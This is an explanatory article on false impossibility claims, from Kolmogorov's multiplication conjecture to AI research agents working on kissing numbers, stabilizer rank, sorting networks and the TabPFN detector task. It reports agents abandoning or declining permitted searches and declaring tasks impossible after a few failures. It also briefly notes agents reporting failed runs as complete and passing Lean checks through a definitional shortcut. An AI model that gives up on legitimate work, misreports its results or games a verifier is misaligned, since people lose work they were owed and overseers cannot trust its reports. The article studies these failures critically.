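# False impossibility claims by AI research agents, and how groups overturn them

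## What it means to claim that something cannot be done

An impossibility claim is a statement that no method of a stated kind can reach a stated result. Some of these claims are theorems. Others are guesses or summaries of failed attempts, and now and then one turns out to be wrong. A false limit is an impossibility claim that turns out to be wrong, or a supposed best possible value that somebody later beats. Human scientists have long announced false limits, and AI research agents have begun to do so too. The practical questions are how these claims come about and how a group of researchers can discover the mistake before everyone stops looking.

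### Kolmogorov's conjecture

Around 1956 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n² steps. The method taught in schools takes about that many because it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two three-digit numbers need nine single-digit products and two thousand-digit numbers need a million. Kolmogorov's main reason was that people had multiplied this way for some 4,000 years, and if a faster method existed, surely somebody would have found it. David Harvey, a mathematician who later worked on the same problem, described this in The Conversation's *Multiplication of two numbers is easy, right?* as an argument from ignorance, the fallacy of treating the lack of a known counterexample as proof. The method's age was also weak evidence because hardly anyone had looked for a faster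 one, since few people had to multiply very long numbers before computers. Even Gauss never considered improving the method, according to the University of Seville's *Multiplication is easier than you might think*.

In the autumn of 1960 Kolmogorov presented the conjecture at a seminar at Moscow State University. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, set out to prove it. In *The complexity of computations* (1995) he recalled that within a week the algorithm he had meant to use for the proof gave him a faster method instead. Kolmogorov was "very agitated because this contradicted his very plausible conjecture". Kolmogorov presented the method to the seminar himself, and then the seminar ended. He also wrote up the result and sent it to a journal as the two-page *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers* (1962), under the names of Karatsuba and Yuri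 Ofman, who had a separate result in it. Karatsuba learned of the paper when the reprints arrived.

Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* works the trick through for 12 × 34. Call the digits a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and d = 4. Then

12 × 34 = (10a + b)(10c + d) = 100ac + 10(ad + bc) + bd.

The school method computes four products here: ac, ad, bc and bd. But the answer needs only the sum of ad and bc, and

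ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd.

Three products are therefore enough: ac = 3, bd = 8 and (1 + 2)(3 + 4) = 21. The middle term is 21 − 3 − 8 = 10, and the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. This method needs a few extra additions and subtractions, but they are fast, since adding two n-digit numbers takes a number of steps proportional to n.

One product saved out of four sounds like little, but the saving compounds. Split two long numbers in half, and the same identity turns their product into three products of half the length. Split those again, and so on down to single digits. If M(n) is the number of steps for n digits, then

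M(n) ≤ 3·M(n/2) + C·n,

where C·n covers the additions. When n = 2^k, it takes k halvings to reach single digits, and the procedure ends with 3^k digit products. Since k = log₂ n, that number equals n^(log₂ 3), or about n^1.585. The additions do not spoil the result. After j rounds of splitting there are 3^j pieces, each n/2^j digits long, so the additions at that level cost C·n·(3/2)^j, and the total over all levels stays below 2C·3^k. (The sums a + b and c + d can run to an extra digit; a variant that uses differences avoids this.) The school method makes four products at every split and ends with 4^k, which is n². For n = 1,024, ten halvings, that means 1,048,576 digit products against Karatsuba's 59,049.

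### Four claims that sound alike

"It cannot be done" can be shorthand for at least four different statements, and they deserve very different amounts of trust.

The strongest kind of impossibility claim is a theorem, because its proof covers every method in some class, including methods nobody has thought of yet. For example, no method can add two n-digit numbers without reading all 2n digits, because changing any digit changes the sum. Larger theorems hold only under certain assumptions, called scope conditions. Kolmogorov's n² bound for multiplication is a theorem under the right conditions. Gashkov and Sergeev (2020), in *Multiplication*, describe a model of computation called the planar cell circuit, a rectangle of square cells that each hold a logic element or a piece of wiring, where every cell counts toward the total. N. A. Shkalikova proved that multiplication in this model takes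 on the order of n² cells. In another model, where the processor handles a short block of digits in a single step, multiplication takes time proportional to n. Karatsuba's method contradicts neither result, because each model counts something different.

Refuting a theorem requires finding an error in the proof, or a counterexample that meets all the conditions, which shows that the proof contains an error. A method that works by violating a condition does not refute the theorem, because the theorem did not apply to it. The awkward cases are those where nobody has noticed the condition, as with John von Neumann's 1932 proof about quantum mechanics.

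A conjectured bound has supporting reasons but no proof. Those reasons can be good, such as a theorem that covers a restricted class of methods or a long record of determined, failed attempts from different directions. Kolmogorov had little evidence of either kind. To his credit, he presented his claim as a conjecture to a room full of people who might work on it, which is a large part of why it was disproved so quickly.

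Its successor, which Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen proposed in 1971, lasted longer. They conjectured that the best possible method would take about n log n steps, only slightly more than n. Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached that figure in 2019, and Gashkov and Sergeev wrote soon afterwards that many researchers were inclined to think it could not be improved. Harvey expected the same, but recalled what had happened to Kolmogorov's conjecture. There was still almost no proof of the limit. *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026) notes that no non-trivial lower bound is known that holds in general and without unproven assumptions. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-discovered algorithm that beats n log n, and a single faster method is enough to refute such a conjecture. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a much more influential conjecture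 about speed limits, was refuted the same month.

The third kind of claim rests on a plateau, a stretch of work in which the best score stops improving, whatever the cause. One example comes from the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In the plane it is six, but mathematicians know the exact value only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In dimension 11, the record stood at 582 for roughly 40 years. A construction from 2022 raised it to 592, and AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, then raised it to 593. In 2026 it reached 604 on EinsteinArena, an open platform for AI agents described in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) reports new records in nineteen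 dimensions.

A list of dated scores is enough to show a plateau, and the statement "the record stood at 582 for 40 years" is still true. But any inference that 582 was the maximum was wrong. Proving a maximum requires an upper bound equal to the record, and in most dimensions the best known upper bound is still far above it.

The last kind of claim is a report that an attempt failed. It needs an account of what the researchers tried, with which tools and for how long. A later success does not refute the report, because it covers only that attempt. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) applies this as a rule for reading tests of AI, treating a limitation measured on one model as evidence about that model on that date. When FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of it. By September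 2026 the best model scored 98% on a later, revised set.

The software around a model matters as well. One agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 produced two papers in six days, and experts rejected both. Reviewers put papers from a different system, which used the same model for its coding and experiments, on a par with accepted conference papers. The tasks differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it makes "the model cannot do it" a risky summary of the first result. The title of a well-known 2024 paper, "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet", is a good example to follow because "yet" limits the claim to the time of writing.

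### One success against any number of failures

The claim "no method can do this" covers all methods, so one method that works disproves it. However many attempts fail, the claim remains unproven, because each failure rules out only the method tried, in the form it was tried, and the number of untried methods is unlimited.

OpenAI's first algorithm also refutes the conjecture even though its improvement is too small to be useful. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, gives its running time as n times (log n) to the power 1 − 1.63 × 10⁻⁵⁵. For numbers with 10⁸⁰ digits, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, that change in the exponent reduces the running time by less than one part in 10⁵⁴. Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that it is useful only for inputs larger than any computer will ever handle, and adds that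 a better one already exists.

Failures do still count as evidence. Suppose someone gives even odds that a method exists, and thinks that each independent attempt would have a one-in-twenty chance of finding it if it does. After twenty failures, the probability that the method exists drops from 50% to about 26%. After a hundred, it is below 1%. These figures support giving up only if the attempts are independent and each has a real chance of success. If all of them share an assumption that excludes the method, the chance per attempt is zero, and any number of failures leaves the odds unchanged. The 4,000 years behind Kolmogorov's conjecture were close to this case, because people had used long multiplication and had hardly searched for anything else.

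A proof of impossibility covers every possible method, including those not yet invented. For example, the argument that adding numbers requires reading every digit applies to any future method of addition. Such a proof can therefore make a universal negative certain. A long list of failures can't replace it, because the list covers only the methods already tried.

### Research agents, verifiers and shared records

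A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a programming environment, and chooses and carries out research steps with little supervision. Gusev and Bernal Neira, at Purdue University, gave commercially available agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and software, and a standing instruction to make progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within a few weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in five fields. The prompts also asked the agents to keep negative results and to have an agent with no memory of the work review each finding. The researchers estimated that a full human review would take months, so if an agent decides that an approach is hopeless, it may be a long time before any person reads why. The agent's own report is weak evidence. In one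 benchmark that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, three quarters of the failed runs in one common agent program ended with a message that the work was complete.

This calls for a verifier, a program or procedure that checks a proposed solution without relying on the proposer's word. On EinsteinArena, each problem's verifier is public Python code that scores submissions. For the kissing number, the code checks the distances between hundreds of points, and the organisers had to raise its precision to 80 digits because ordinary computer arithmetic could not separate valid arrangements from nearly valid ones. For proofs, the usual verifier is Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a group of agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition.

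Verifiers also help far more in showing that something can be done than in showing that it cannot. The kissing-number code can confirm an arrangement of 604 spheres in dimension 11, but no submission to it could show that 605 is impossible. An agent that claims there is nothing to find has no object to submit, only an argument, and often no more than a log of its attempts.

Agents seldom work alone. A group is several agents or people who work on one problem and can see some of each other's results. Its shared record is the forum, memory file, archive or literature through which they pass on findings, and it can spread a false impossibility claim as easily as a useful technique. EinsteinArena has a leaderboard for the best solutions and a discussion board for everything else, including half-working constructions, questions and warnings about numerical traps. The platform does not store rejected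 submissions, so a failed attempt is recorded only if the agent writes about it. Bianchi and colleagues remark that a thread full of failures without explanation is noise. Human mathematicians use journals and seminars for the same purpose. Karatsuba learned of the conjecture at Kolmogorov's seminar, and everyone else there learned of the refutation within a few meetings.

### Limits that are real

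Some impossibility claims are true, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them all. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, or matrices, takes about n³ steps by the obvious method. In the late 1960s Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and for more than fifty years afterwards people asked how low the exponent could go. It could not go below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the limit was exactly 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, and on 24 November it followed with what Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes as a 111-page preprint. The preprint proved that no method does better, so the exponent cannot be lowered to 2.

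Such a result is useful because anyone looking for a general method with an exponent near 2 can stop, or can look instead at matrices with some special structure, where the theorem may not apply. The n log n limit failed for multiplication in general but holds under a narrower condition. Gashkov and Sergeev cite a proof by Michael Paterson, Michael Fischer and Albert Meyer that it is a lower bound for multiplication in real time, where the machine must produce each digit of the product before it receives the next digit of the input.

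So researchers need to tell true impossibility claims from false ones, usually from a sentence in a paper or forum post that reads the same in both cases. A researcher who believes a false claim gives up on something that could have been found, while one who ignores a true claim can lose years to a search that could not succeed.

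## Recorded cases in which AI research agents declared a limit

Only two documented cases come close to an AI agent announcing a false limit. In October 2026 an agent declined to look for a better solution to a problem in quantum computing, saying it was an open research problem. Within an hour and a half, another copy of the same model had found one. In the other case, an AI system found an arrangement of spheres that its researchers labelled "conjectured optimal", and a different AI system later found a larger one. Nobody in either case stated that a better result was impossible. Both accounts come from people who built the systems and chose the problems, so they do not show how often agents make such mistakes.

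Published accounts contain many more records that nobody had called the best possible and that somebody later beat. The kissing number in dimension 11 is the best-documented example.

### From 593 to 604 spheres

When the company Together AI opened EinsteinArena on 19 March 2026, the record in dimension 11 was AlphaEvolve's 593, and the platform asked for 594. An arrangement is either valid or invalid, which tells a search program nothing about how close it is, so the verifier gave partial scores. Give every sphere radius 1 and put the middle one at the origin. The centres of the others then lie at distance 2 from the origin, and two spheres overlap when their centres xᵢ and xⱼ are less than 2 apart. The score adds up the shortfall over all pairs:

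C = Σ max(0, 2 − |xᵢ − xⱼ|).

A score of zero means that the arrangement is valid.

The first submissions brought small improvements, and then the scores levelled off. On 8 April an agent called alpha_omega_agents submitted an arrangement with a different geometry and a total overlap of 0.0119. According to Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026), other agents spent hours refining it and trading first place on the leaderboard, while the organisers rewrote the verifier overnight to handle the higher precision. The organisers later compared the submissions and found that three agents (alpha_omega_agents, CHRONOS and KawaiiCorgi) had kept the same 17,088 pairs of spheres in contact while shrinking the overlap. LSQR, a standard method for solving large systems of equations, cut the overlap from about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁵⁰. Finally, rounding the coordinates, so that 1.9999… became exactly 2, removed the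 overlap entirely. By 11 April the agents had a valid arrangement of 604 spheres.

The final arrangement is simple enough to check by hand. The agents' arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres all share a core of 496 centres with whole-number coordinates. The arrangement of 604 keeps that core and adds 108 centres with irrational coordinates. Two centres at distance 2 from the origin are at least 2 apart exactly when their dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, is at most 2. Many core centres have a 1 or −1 in one of the last three coordinates. Of the new centres, 96 combine a 1 or −1 in two of the first eight coordinates with a vector of length √2 in the last three. If that vector pointed along a coordinate axis, the new centre's dot product with a core centre could reach 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and the spheres would overlap. The construction tilts the vector so that no coordinate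 exceeds two thirds of its length, which keeps the dot product to at most 1 + (2/3)√2, or about 1.94. The other twelve new centres are nonzero only in the last three coordinates.

A search limited to whole-number coordinates could never have found this arrangement, so stalling at 600 would not have been evidence about the kissing number.

The organisers' analysis of the forum can't show whether any agent declared 593 or 600 to be the limit. They had GPT-5.5 propose categories for the posts, merged some and dropped others, including any that did not recur across several posts, and then sorted the posts by keyword. The final categories include new scores, small refinements, new geometries and returns to an old approach, but none covers claims that a record is optimal or that an approach can go no further. If agents made only a handful of such claims, they would have been sorted into other categories.

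### A plateau that a different formula broke

On another EinsteinArena problem, the second autocorrelation inequality, the agents got stuck because of how they had written down the task. They choose a function f that is never negative, and combine it with itself by an operation called convolution to get a second function g. The score is

C = ∫g² / (∫g · max g),

and higher is better. It can't exceed 1, because g² is never larger than g times the maximum of g. That upper limit is a theorem with a one-line proof. How close to 1 a function can get is an open question, and AlphaEvolve had reached 0.9610.

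In Kang, in *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems*, a student describes working on it for a week with a team of AI agents. The agents launched experiments on their own around the clock, compared the results and decided what to try next, until their score stopped improving. Kang then suggested Dinkelbach's method, which replaces the ratio with a difference. Take the best ratio so far, call it λ, and look for a function that maximises

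∫g² − λ · ∫g · max g.

Any function that makes this expression positive has a ratio above λ, so it sets a new record, and its ratio becomes the next λ. The problem is mathematically the same, but small changes to f that did not help under the old formula can now increase the value of the new one. With this method and two other changes to the search, the team reached a ratio of 0.96199 using functions with 100,000 steps, and later 0.96272 with 1.6 million.

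No agent seems to have called the earlier score a limit, but the case shows the risk of doing so. The agents ran the search well and had plenty of computing time, but they were all searching the same landscape. The number of steps also matters. Any function with 100,000 steps can be written as one with 200,000, so doubling the resolution can only raise the best possible score or leave it unchanged. A plateau at one resolution is therefore weak evidence of the limit at finer ones. Together AI also reports that another agent took first place on this problem while the company was writing its announcement.

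Kang credits the human idea with breaking the plateau, but the write-up does not compare it with what the agents would have found alone in another week. Kang also set up the search that had stalled.

### The Station's mathematics runs

Agents in another environment, the Station, have also produced arrangements of 604 spheres in dimension 11. *The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) describes it as a miniature scientific ecosystem. Agents form hypotheses, run code and publish papers for each other, and no central system assigns the work. Six agents are typically active at a time, according to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), which used the Station for research with no clear score. The agents run on different models and see different parts of the work.

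In 2026 researchers gave the Station twelve construction problems from AlphaEvolve's catalogue and two further case studies. On five problems the agents obtained results new to the literature, including an infinite family of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, and the 604-sphere arrangements. During periodic "holidays", the agents set their work aside and received random prompts meant to encourage open-ended thinking.

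Neither group of agents that reached 604 has shown that it is the maximum, but the Station's agents did establish a limit on Erdős's minimum overlap problem. The task is to choose a function on the interval from 0 to 2, with values between 0 and 1 and an average of one half, that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of its complement. The score is the largest overlap over all shifts, and lower is better. The score of each submitted function is therefore an upper bound on the best possible score. By mid-April 2026, more than ten agents on EinsteinArena had submitted 22 constructions and opened 37 discussion threads without beating the solution found by Together AI's own agents. This plateau did not show that a better solution was impossible.

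The Station's agents instead worked on the lower bound, a value that no function can get below, and raised it substantially. Their result is a proven impossibility claim, so AI agents can declare limits correctly.

The researchers released all of the Station's raw dialogues, together with the proofs and the verification code. The dialogues might include false limits that one agent announced and another overturned, which a list of published results would not show. This makes the Station one of the few places where an outsider could count such claims, including those the agents dropped before they published anything.

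### "Conjectured optimal" in dimension 25

The kissing number in dimension 25 is a clearer case of a wrong guess about the best possible value. The exact answer in dimension 24 is 196,560 spheres, and at least as many fit in dimension 25. Researchers who built an AI system to search for kissing arrangements reported one with 197,056 spheres in dimension 25 and labeled that value "conjectured optimal" on a chart. In September 2026, *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* reported an arrangement of 197,580 spheres that a multi-agent system called Qiushi Engine had found.

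The improvement is small relative to the total because most of those spheres carry over from dimension 24 with almost no extra work. The first arrangement has 496 more spheres than the dimension 24 answer, and the second has 1,020 more. The chart that contains the conjecture also includes AlphaEvolve's 2025 result in dimension 11, so the conjecture lasted less than two years.

This limit was false, but it is hard to attribute to an AI agent. The label appears in the researchers' own chart, so it is best read as a human judgement about a machine's result. Like Kolmogorov, the researchers presented it as a conjecture. The Qiushi Engine researchers reduced each of their results to an explicit argument and a finite certificate that anyone can check, so there can be no dispute about which number is larger.

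A claim can also survive when the proof behind it fails. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe mathematical bounds that their agents had checked with a program. In a later audit, another agent found that the program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The program had not enforced some of the conditions that made the steps valid, and some inferences that should have been exact were off by up to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The agents repaired the program, reran every record and withdrew the earlier claim. They kept the old files so others could trace the change.

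Nobody has shown any of those bounds to be false, but withdrawing the claim was still right because the agents no longer had a valid argument for it. Calling this a false limit would overstate the error, but it was not a success either, because an invalid proof had passed the check.

### An agent that declined to search

Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent that worked on fourteen problems over six days in October 2026, for about $180 in model usage. A fresh copy of Claude Sonnet 5.5 makes each attempt. It gets an earlier solution, some notes and a general strategy, and has up to an hour to write and run its own search programs.

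One of the problems, from quantum computing, concerned the stabilizer rank of several copies of the T state. Stabilizer states are a family of quantum states that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. The stabilizer rank of any other state is the smallest number of stabilizer states that add up to it, with suitable weights, so a state with a lower rank takes less computation to simulate. Quantum computers use the T state for operations that stabilizer states can't provide. For one to four copies, the exact ranks are 2, 2, 3 and 4. For seven copies, the best known value was 12, which follows from multiplying the ranks for three and four copies.

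In the first session, on 21 October, six agents made one attempt each, and none found a better solution. Two of them ran no search. Ganesan reports that one of these two called the task an open research problem. The other spent its attempt "hardening" the starting solution, roughly as its assigned strategy had suggested, although that solution already equalled the record.

The first agent was right that the rank for seven copies was an open research problem and had stayed at 12 in the published literature. But that is a poor reason to skip an hour of searching, especially in a system built to work on open problems. The agent had no evidence about how this search would turn out because it had not run it.

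Ganesan then replaced the strategies, which he had written for ordinary optimisation tasks, with ones for mathematics. One new strategy was to build candidates from symmetry and known constructions. The notes also listed a promising direction that nobody had tried. The next session began less than an hour after the first. An agent started from three simple stabilizer states, applied symmetric operations to them and collected between 396 and 540 states. It then searched for small subsets that added up to the target. It matched the record of 12 in 40 seconds, reached 11 within a few minutes and then got to 10. The whole attempt took 27 minutes and cost $4.15. Exact arithmetic confirmed the answer, and Ganesan checked it again with separate code.

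Since both agents were copies of the same model, a lack of ability can't explain the first refusal. The refusal doesn't explain the whole difference between the sessions, because four agents in the first session did search and found nothing. Ganesan also changed the strategies between the sessions and ran only one session under each set, so the effect of the new instructions is hard to separate from luck. The case does show that the agent treated "open research problem", a label for the state of the literature, as a forecast of its own chances.

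A second problem in the same campaign shows that the way a search scores results can produce a plateau. The task was to prepare a state used in quantum error correction with as few two-qubit gates as possible, arranged in as few layers as possible. One published circuit used 44 gates in eight layers. In the first session, all four agents returned the starting circuit. Their search accepted a result only if every qubit ended up in one particular basis, although the rules allowed free single-qubit gates that could have corrected the basis afterwards. An agent in the next session relaxed this condition, rewrote the search program to run about a hundred times faster, and found a six-layer circuit in under a minute. It did not find a 43-gate circuit after about 10 billion evaluations, and Ganesan lists that result as "not found".

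### A billion candidates

Ganesan later ran the system three times with no human step between the goal and the final report. In one run, it looked for a smaller sorting network, a fixed list of comparisons that sorts any input by swapping each compared pair that is in the wrong order. The best known network for 31 inputs has 180 comparisons, unchanged since 2017, and mathematicians have proved only that at least 141 are necessary.

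Two of the six agents in this run judged further search hopeless. One had considered deleting two comparisons from the record network and inserting one elsewhere, which would leave 179. It estimated about a billion ways to do this, decided that was too many for its budget, and ran no search. The other checked that no single comparison could simply be removed, then stopped.

The first agent's estimate depended on how fast it could test a network. The search programs at the time managed about 52,000 tests a second per core, so a billion tests on four cores would take about 80 minutes, longer than an agent gets. In the same round, another agent began testing each network first on inputs that earlier candidates had failed to sort. Most bad networks fail this quick test, and the speed rose to about 300,000 tests a second per core. At that rate, a billion candidates would take about 14 minutes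 on four cores, if they were no harder to test than the others.

So the search was probably feasible, but the agent that dismissed it could not have known this, because the faster program did not exist yet. The search might still have failed. The agent with the faster program searched different candidates and found no valid network of 179 comparisons. In the last round, an agent got down to 179 comparisons with only one pattern of zeros and ones still unsorted. This was a failure, since a network has to sort every pattern, but it does not make the task look hopeless.

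Ganesan plans to forbid agents from returning the starting solution without a search. In at least ten of 104 recorded attempts across the fourteen earlier problems, agents returned it essentially unchanged. That figure doesn't measure how often agents declare false limits, because some of those agents were following cautious instructions and some of the starting solutions may be impossible to beat.

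### Reports that claimed only a tie

The final reports of the three autonomous runs were much more careful about claiming impossibility than the agents that had declined to search. The first run looked for the largest set of 16-digit binary words that can still be told apart after any two digits are lost. The record was 223 words, and the proven upper bound was 487. After several kinds of search failed to find a 224th word, the report stated that the result tied the record and that it did not claim "the impossibility of 224". The report on sorting networks did not claim that 179 comparisons were impossible. It also noted that every search had started from the record network and kept its first part fixed, which matters to anyone deciding whether to keep looking. The third run, on another kind of code, ended at the known record of 186 words. Its report added that the literature searches had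 run into usage limits, so a newer paper might exist.

Ganesan's instructions partly explain this caution. Every report had to include a statement of what it did not claim, written by an agent that had not taken part in the search. Without such a requirement, agents can be less careful. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a human expert criticised an agent's conclusion as "a huge leap" from limited experiments.

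The earlier campaigns had ended in several failures of the same kind. On one problem, about four measurement bases in a six-dimensional quantum system, some 35,000 restarted searches led back to the known solution. Every agent had searched around that solution, so the restarts were far from independent and are weaker evidence that it is the best possible than their number suggests. Ganesan reports them as a measured negative result and does not claim that the solution is optimal.

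The agents also made a mistake about what was already known. In the run on binary words, the agent that chose the problem read the papers and gave the record as 215. An auditing agent then checked the EinsteinArena leaderboard, downloaded a code of 223 words and verified it. "So record 215 is wrong", it wrote, a few minutes after the first agent had finished. Agents on the platform had raised the record from 216 to 223 in five weeks. Without the audit, the system could have rediscovered one of those codes and announced it as a breakthrough. The false claim was about the best known value, not the best possible one.

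The most worrying error in the three runs was in the sorting-network task, where a report could have announced a tie even if an agent had beaten the record. The agent that wrote the task had entered the scoring range backwards, so longer networks received higher scores. The record network scored 0.455, and a better one with 179 comparisons would have scored 0.364. The final check and the report covered only the highest-scoring solution, so the better network would have been left out. The auditing agent had tested the verifier with 23 invalid submissions, all of which the verifier rejected, but had misread the direction of the score. The agent that wrote the report noticed that two figures for the record's score disagreed but didn't work out why. No agent had found a network with 179 comparisons, so the tie was real.

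## How failed attempts turn into "impossible"

Repeated failures are strong evidence that something is impossible only if the attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to have a lot in common, so their attempts may not be independent. An agent that overlooks this can conclude from several failures that nothing will work.

### What ten failures prove

Start at even odds that a solution exists. If there is none, every attempt is certain to fail. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then needs only one more number: the probability L that all the attempts would fail even though a solution exists. After the failures, the probability that a solution exists is

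P = L / (1 + L).

If each attempt would find an existing solution 20% of the time, independently of the others, then L = 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, and P drops from 50% to about 10%. If instead all ten attempts use the same method, which has a 20% chance of being right for the problem and works either every time or never, then L is 0.8 and P drops only to about 44%. P reaches 44% after the first failure, and more failures of the same method don't lower it further.

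| Ten failed attempts | L | Chance that a solution exists |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent methods, each with a 20% chance | 0.107 | 10% |
| Two independent methods, each with a 20% chance, tried five times each | 0.64 | 39% |
| One method with a 20% chance, tried ten times | 0.80 | 44% |
| Ten independent methods, each with a 2% chance | 0.82 | 45% |

The last row shows that trying different methods isn't enough if each was unlikely to work. Ten failures with such methods give about as little evidence that a task is impossible as ten failures with one decent method.

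Real attempts usually fall between full independence and pure repetition. *UpSkill* (2026), a paper on getting more varied answers from language models, describes this with an "effective number of attempts", which is the actual count discounted for correlation. In the second row of the table, ten attempts have an effective number of two.

In practice nobody knows the 20% chance of success. It depends on both the idea and whether the agent carries it out properly, and a broken program can bring it close to zero even for a good idea. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested agents on tasks from published papers, with each paper's new method removed, so every task had a known solution. An agent built on GPT-5 beat the strongest earlier method in only one of 15 runs. The researchers then gave the agent a short description of the hidden idea. On one task, the idea was to train a generative model that would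 supply extra practice data to a learning program. The agent's plan described this correctly, but its generator never produced any data, and its average score was 71, against about 4,100 for the published method. Anyone who saw only the score might conclude that the idea does not work, although the run never tested it.

In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called AIDE ten times on a prediction contest from the website Kaggle, and it won no medals. They then gave it a running list of crashes and known fixes, along with rules for abandoning stuck branches, and ran it ten more times with the same language model. It won a medal every time. The first ten failures came from the software around the model, although they looked like a limit of the model itself.

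### Why copies of a model fail together

Copies of a model have the same weights and often get the same instructions. Random sampling varies the wording of their answers, but they will usually favor the same idea. Ten copies working separately can therefore all try the same method.

Au and colleagues measured a small version of this. AIDE explores several branches of possible programs, and each branch normally has no access to the errors found in the others. In the original system, 46% of the bugs the agent hit were ones it had already hit elsewhere. The shared list cut that to 7.8%. All these runs used GPT-5-mini, a fairly weak model, and a repeated coding error is more minor than a repeated research idea. But repeated errors are enough to make a set of parallel failures look more varied than it was.

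Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on chains of twenty programming requests, in which later requests build on earlier ones. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failure came at the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with 5.4% if the positions had been independent. Some requests are harder than others, which would explain part of the overlap, but that does not make the failures separate pieces of evidence.

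Shared difficulty can't so easily explain why models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models, from Google and the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong on one set of tests, although the companies had announced no connection between them. That pair is extreme, but more accurate models generally tend to share more of their errors, so a team of the strongest models may be less diverse than you would expect from its list of developers.

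Agents also choose from a narrower range of ideas than people do. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares ideas proposed by agents with papers by human scientists in 155 research areas. The agents started from existing papers, and their 219,655 usable proposals were substantially more concentrated than the human papers. If a problem needs an idea from outside that range, collecting more proposals of the same kind won't help much.

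The programming chains also give a rough idea of how far to trust a run of failures. On 44 chains, all ten models failed at the first attempt. Each model then had seven more attempts, and 25 of the 44 chains had at least one success. So for more than half of these chains, "ten models have tried and failed" would have been a poor reason to stop. All eighty attempts failed on the other 19, which may well be beyond these models. But the models often failed at the same point, so those eighty failures are weaker evidence than eighty independent ones would be.

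### A detector that supposedly could not exist

The best-documented case of an agent concluding from a few failures that something cannot be done comes from a July 2026 study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The researchers found two papers that human scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each paper's main question to an agent, which could not look up the answer online. Each paper's authors then graded what the agent wrote. The researchers call this method a shadow evaluation.

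Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 of model usage, additional credits for computing hardware and full web access. Each was instructed to write a paper good enough for a top conference. One agent studied whether changing a language model's weights can adjust its personality traits, and its paper scored 2 out of 6, a "reject". The other agent's paper scored 1, a "strong reject".

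That second paper concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from a table of examples without separate training for each new table. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design a detector for these drops that used the model's internal workings, without knowing the correct answers for the new data. Within fourteen hours, it had considered and rejected six approaches. It had more than a hundred hours left but never tried another. Instead, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result.

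Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, summed up the agent's reasoning as "these 4 things i tried didn't work so it's not possible". Nguyen confirmed from experience that the internal signals the agent had tested don't work. But the agent had tried only a handful of the signals that can be computed from the model, and had tested them mostly on artificially altered data. In terms of the calculation above, the attempts shared a narrow set of ideas and a weak test.

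A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, had warned the agent that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is nearly the same criticism as Nguyen's. Across many rounds of such reviews, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, and did not go back to look for a new approach. They rarely started again with a fresh copy that knew nothing of the failed ideas, though they routinely used such copies for other work. The TabPFN agent finished with 59% of its model budget unspent.

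The paper also concluded, correctly and for a much better reason, that an alarm can't detect a change in the correct answers if the inputs keep the same distribution. This follows from the task, because the alarm receives only the new inputs, and their distribution is the same whether or not the answers have changed. No method could tell the two situations apart. The argument no longer holds if the alarm also receives even a few correct answers.

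Nobody has refuted the broader claim about the model's internals. The study does not describe a detector that would refute it, and the original authors' paper on the subject was still unpublished when the study appeared. The claimed limit is therefore unsupported, but it may be true or false.

The design may have pushed the agent toward claiming impossibility. The agent had to deliver a paper and could not simply report that it had got nowhere. Once its positive ideas had failed, a general negative result was the easiest way to produce one. A human researcher under the same pressure might do the same, but probably not with four days left, as the agent had.

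The other agent also narrowed its options early. It had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours because the early results looked good. It had also dropped its most ambitious claim after one early test found no effect. A rerun of the TabPFN task with different software and a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used up its $3,000 too quickly, in just over two days. It too ended with weak experiments and a negative finding.

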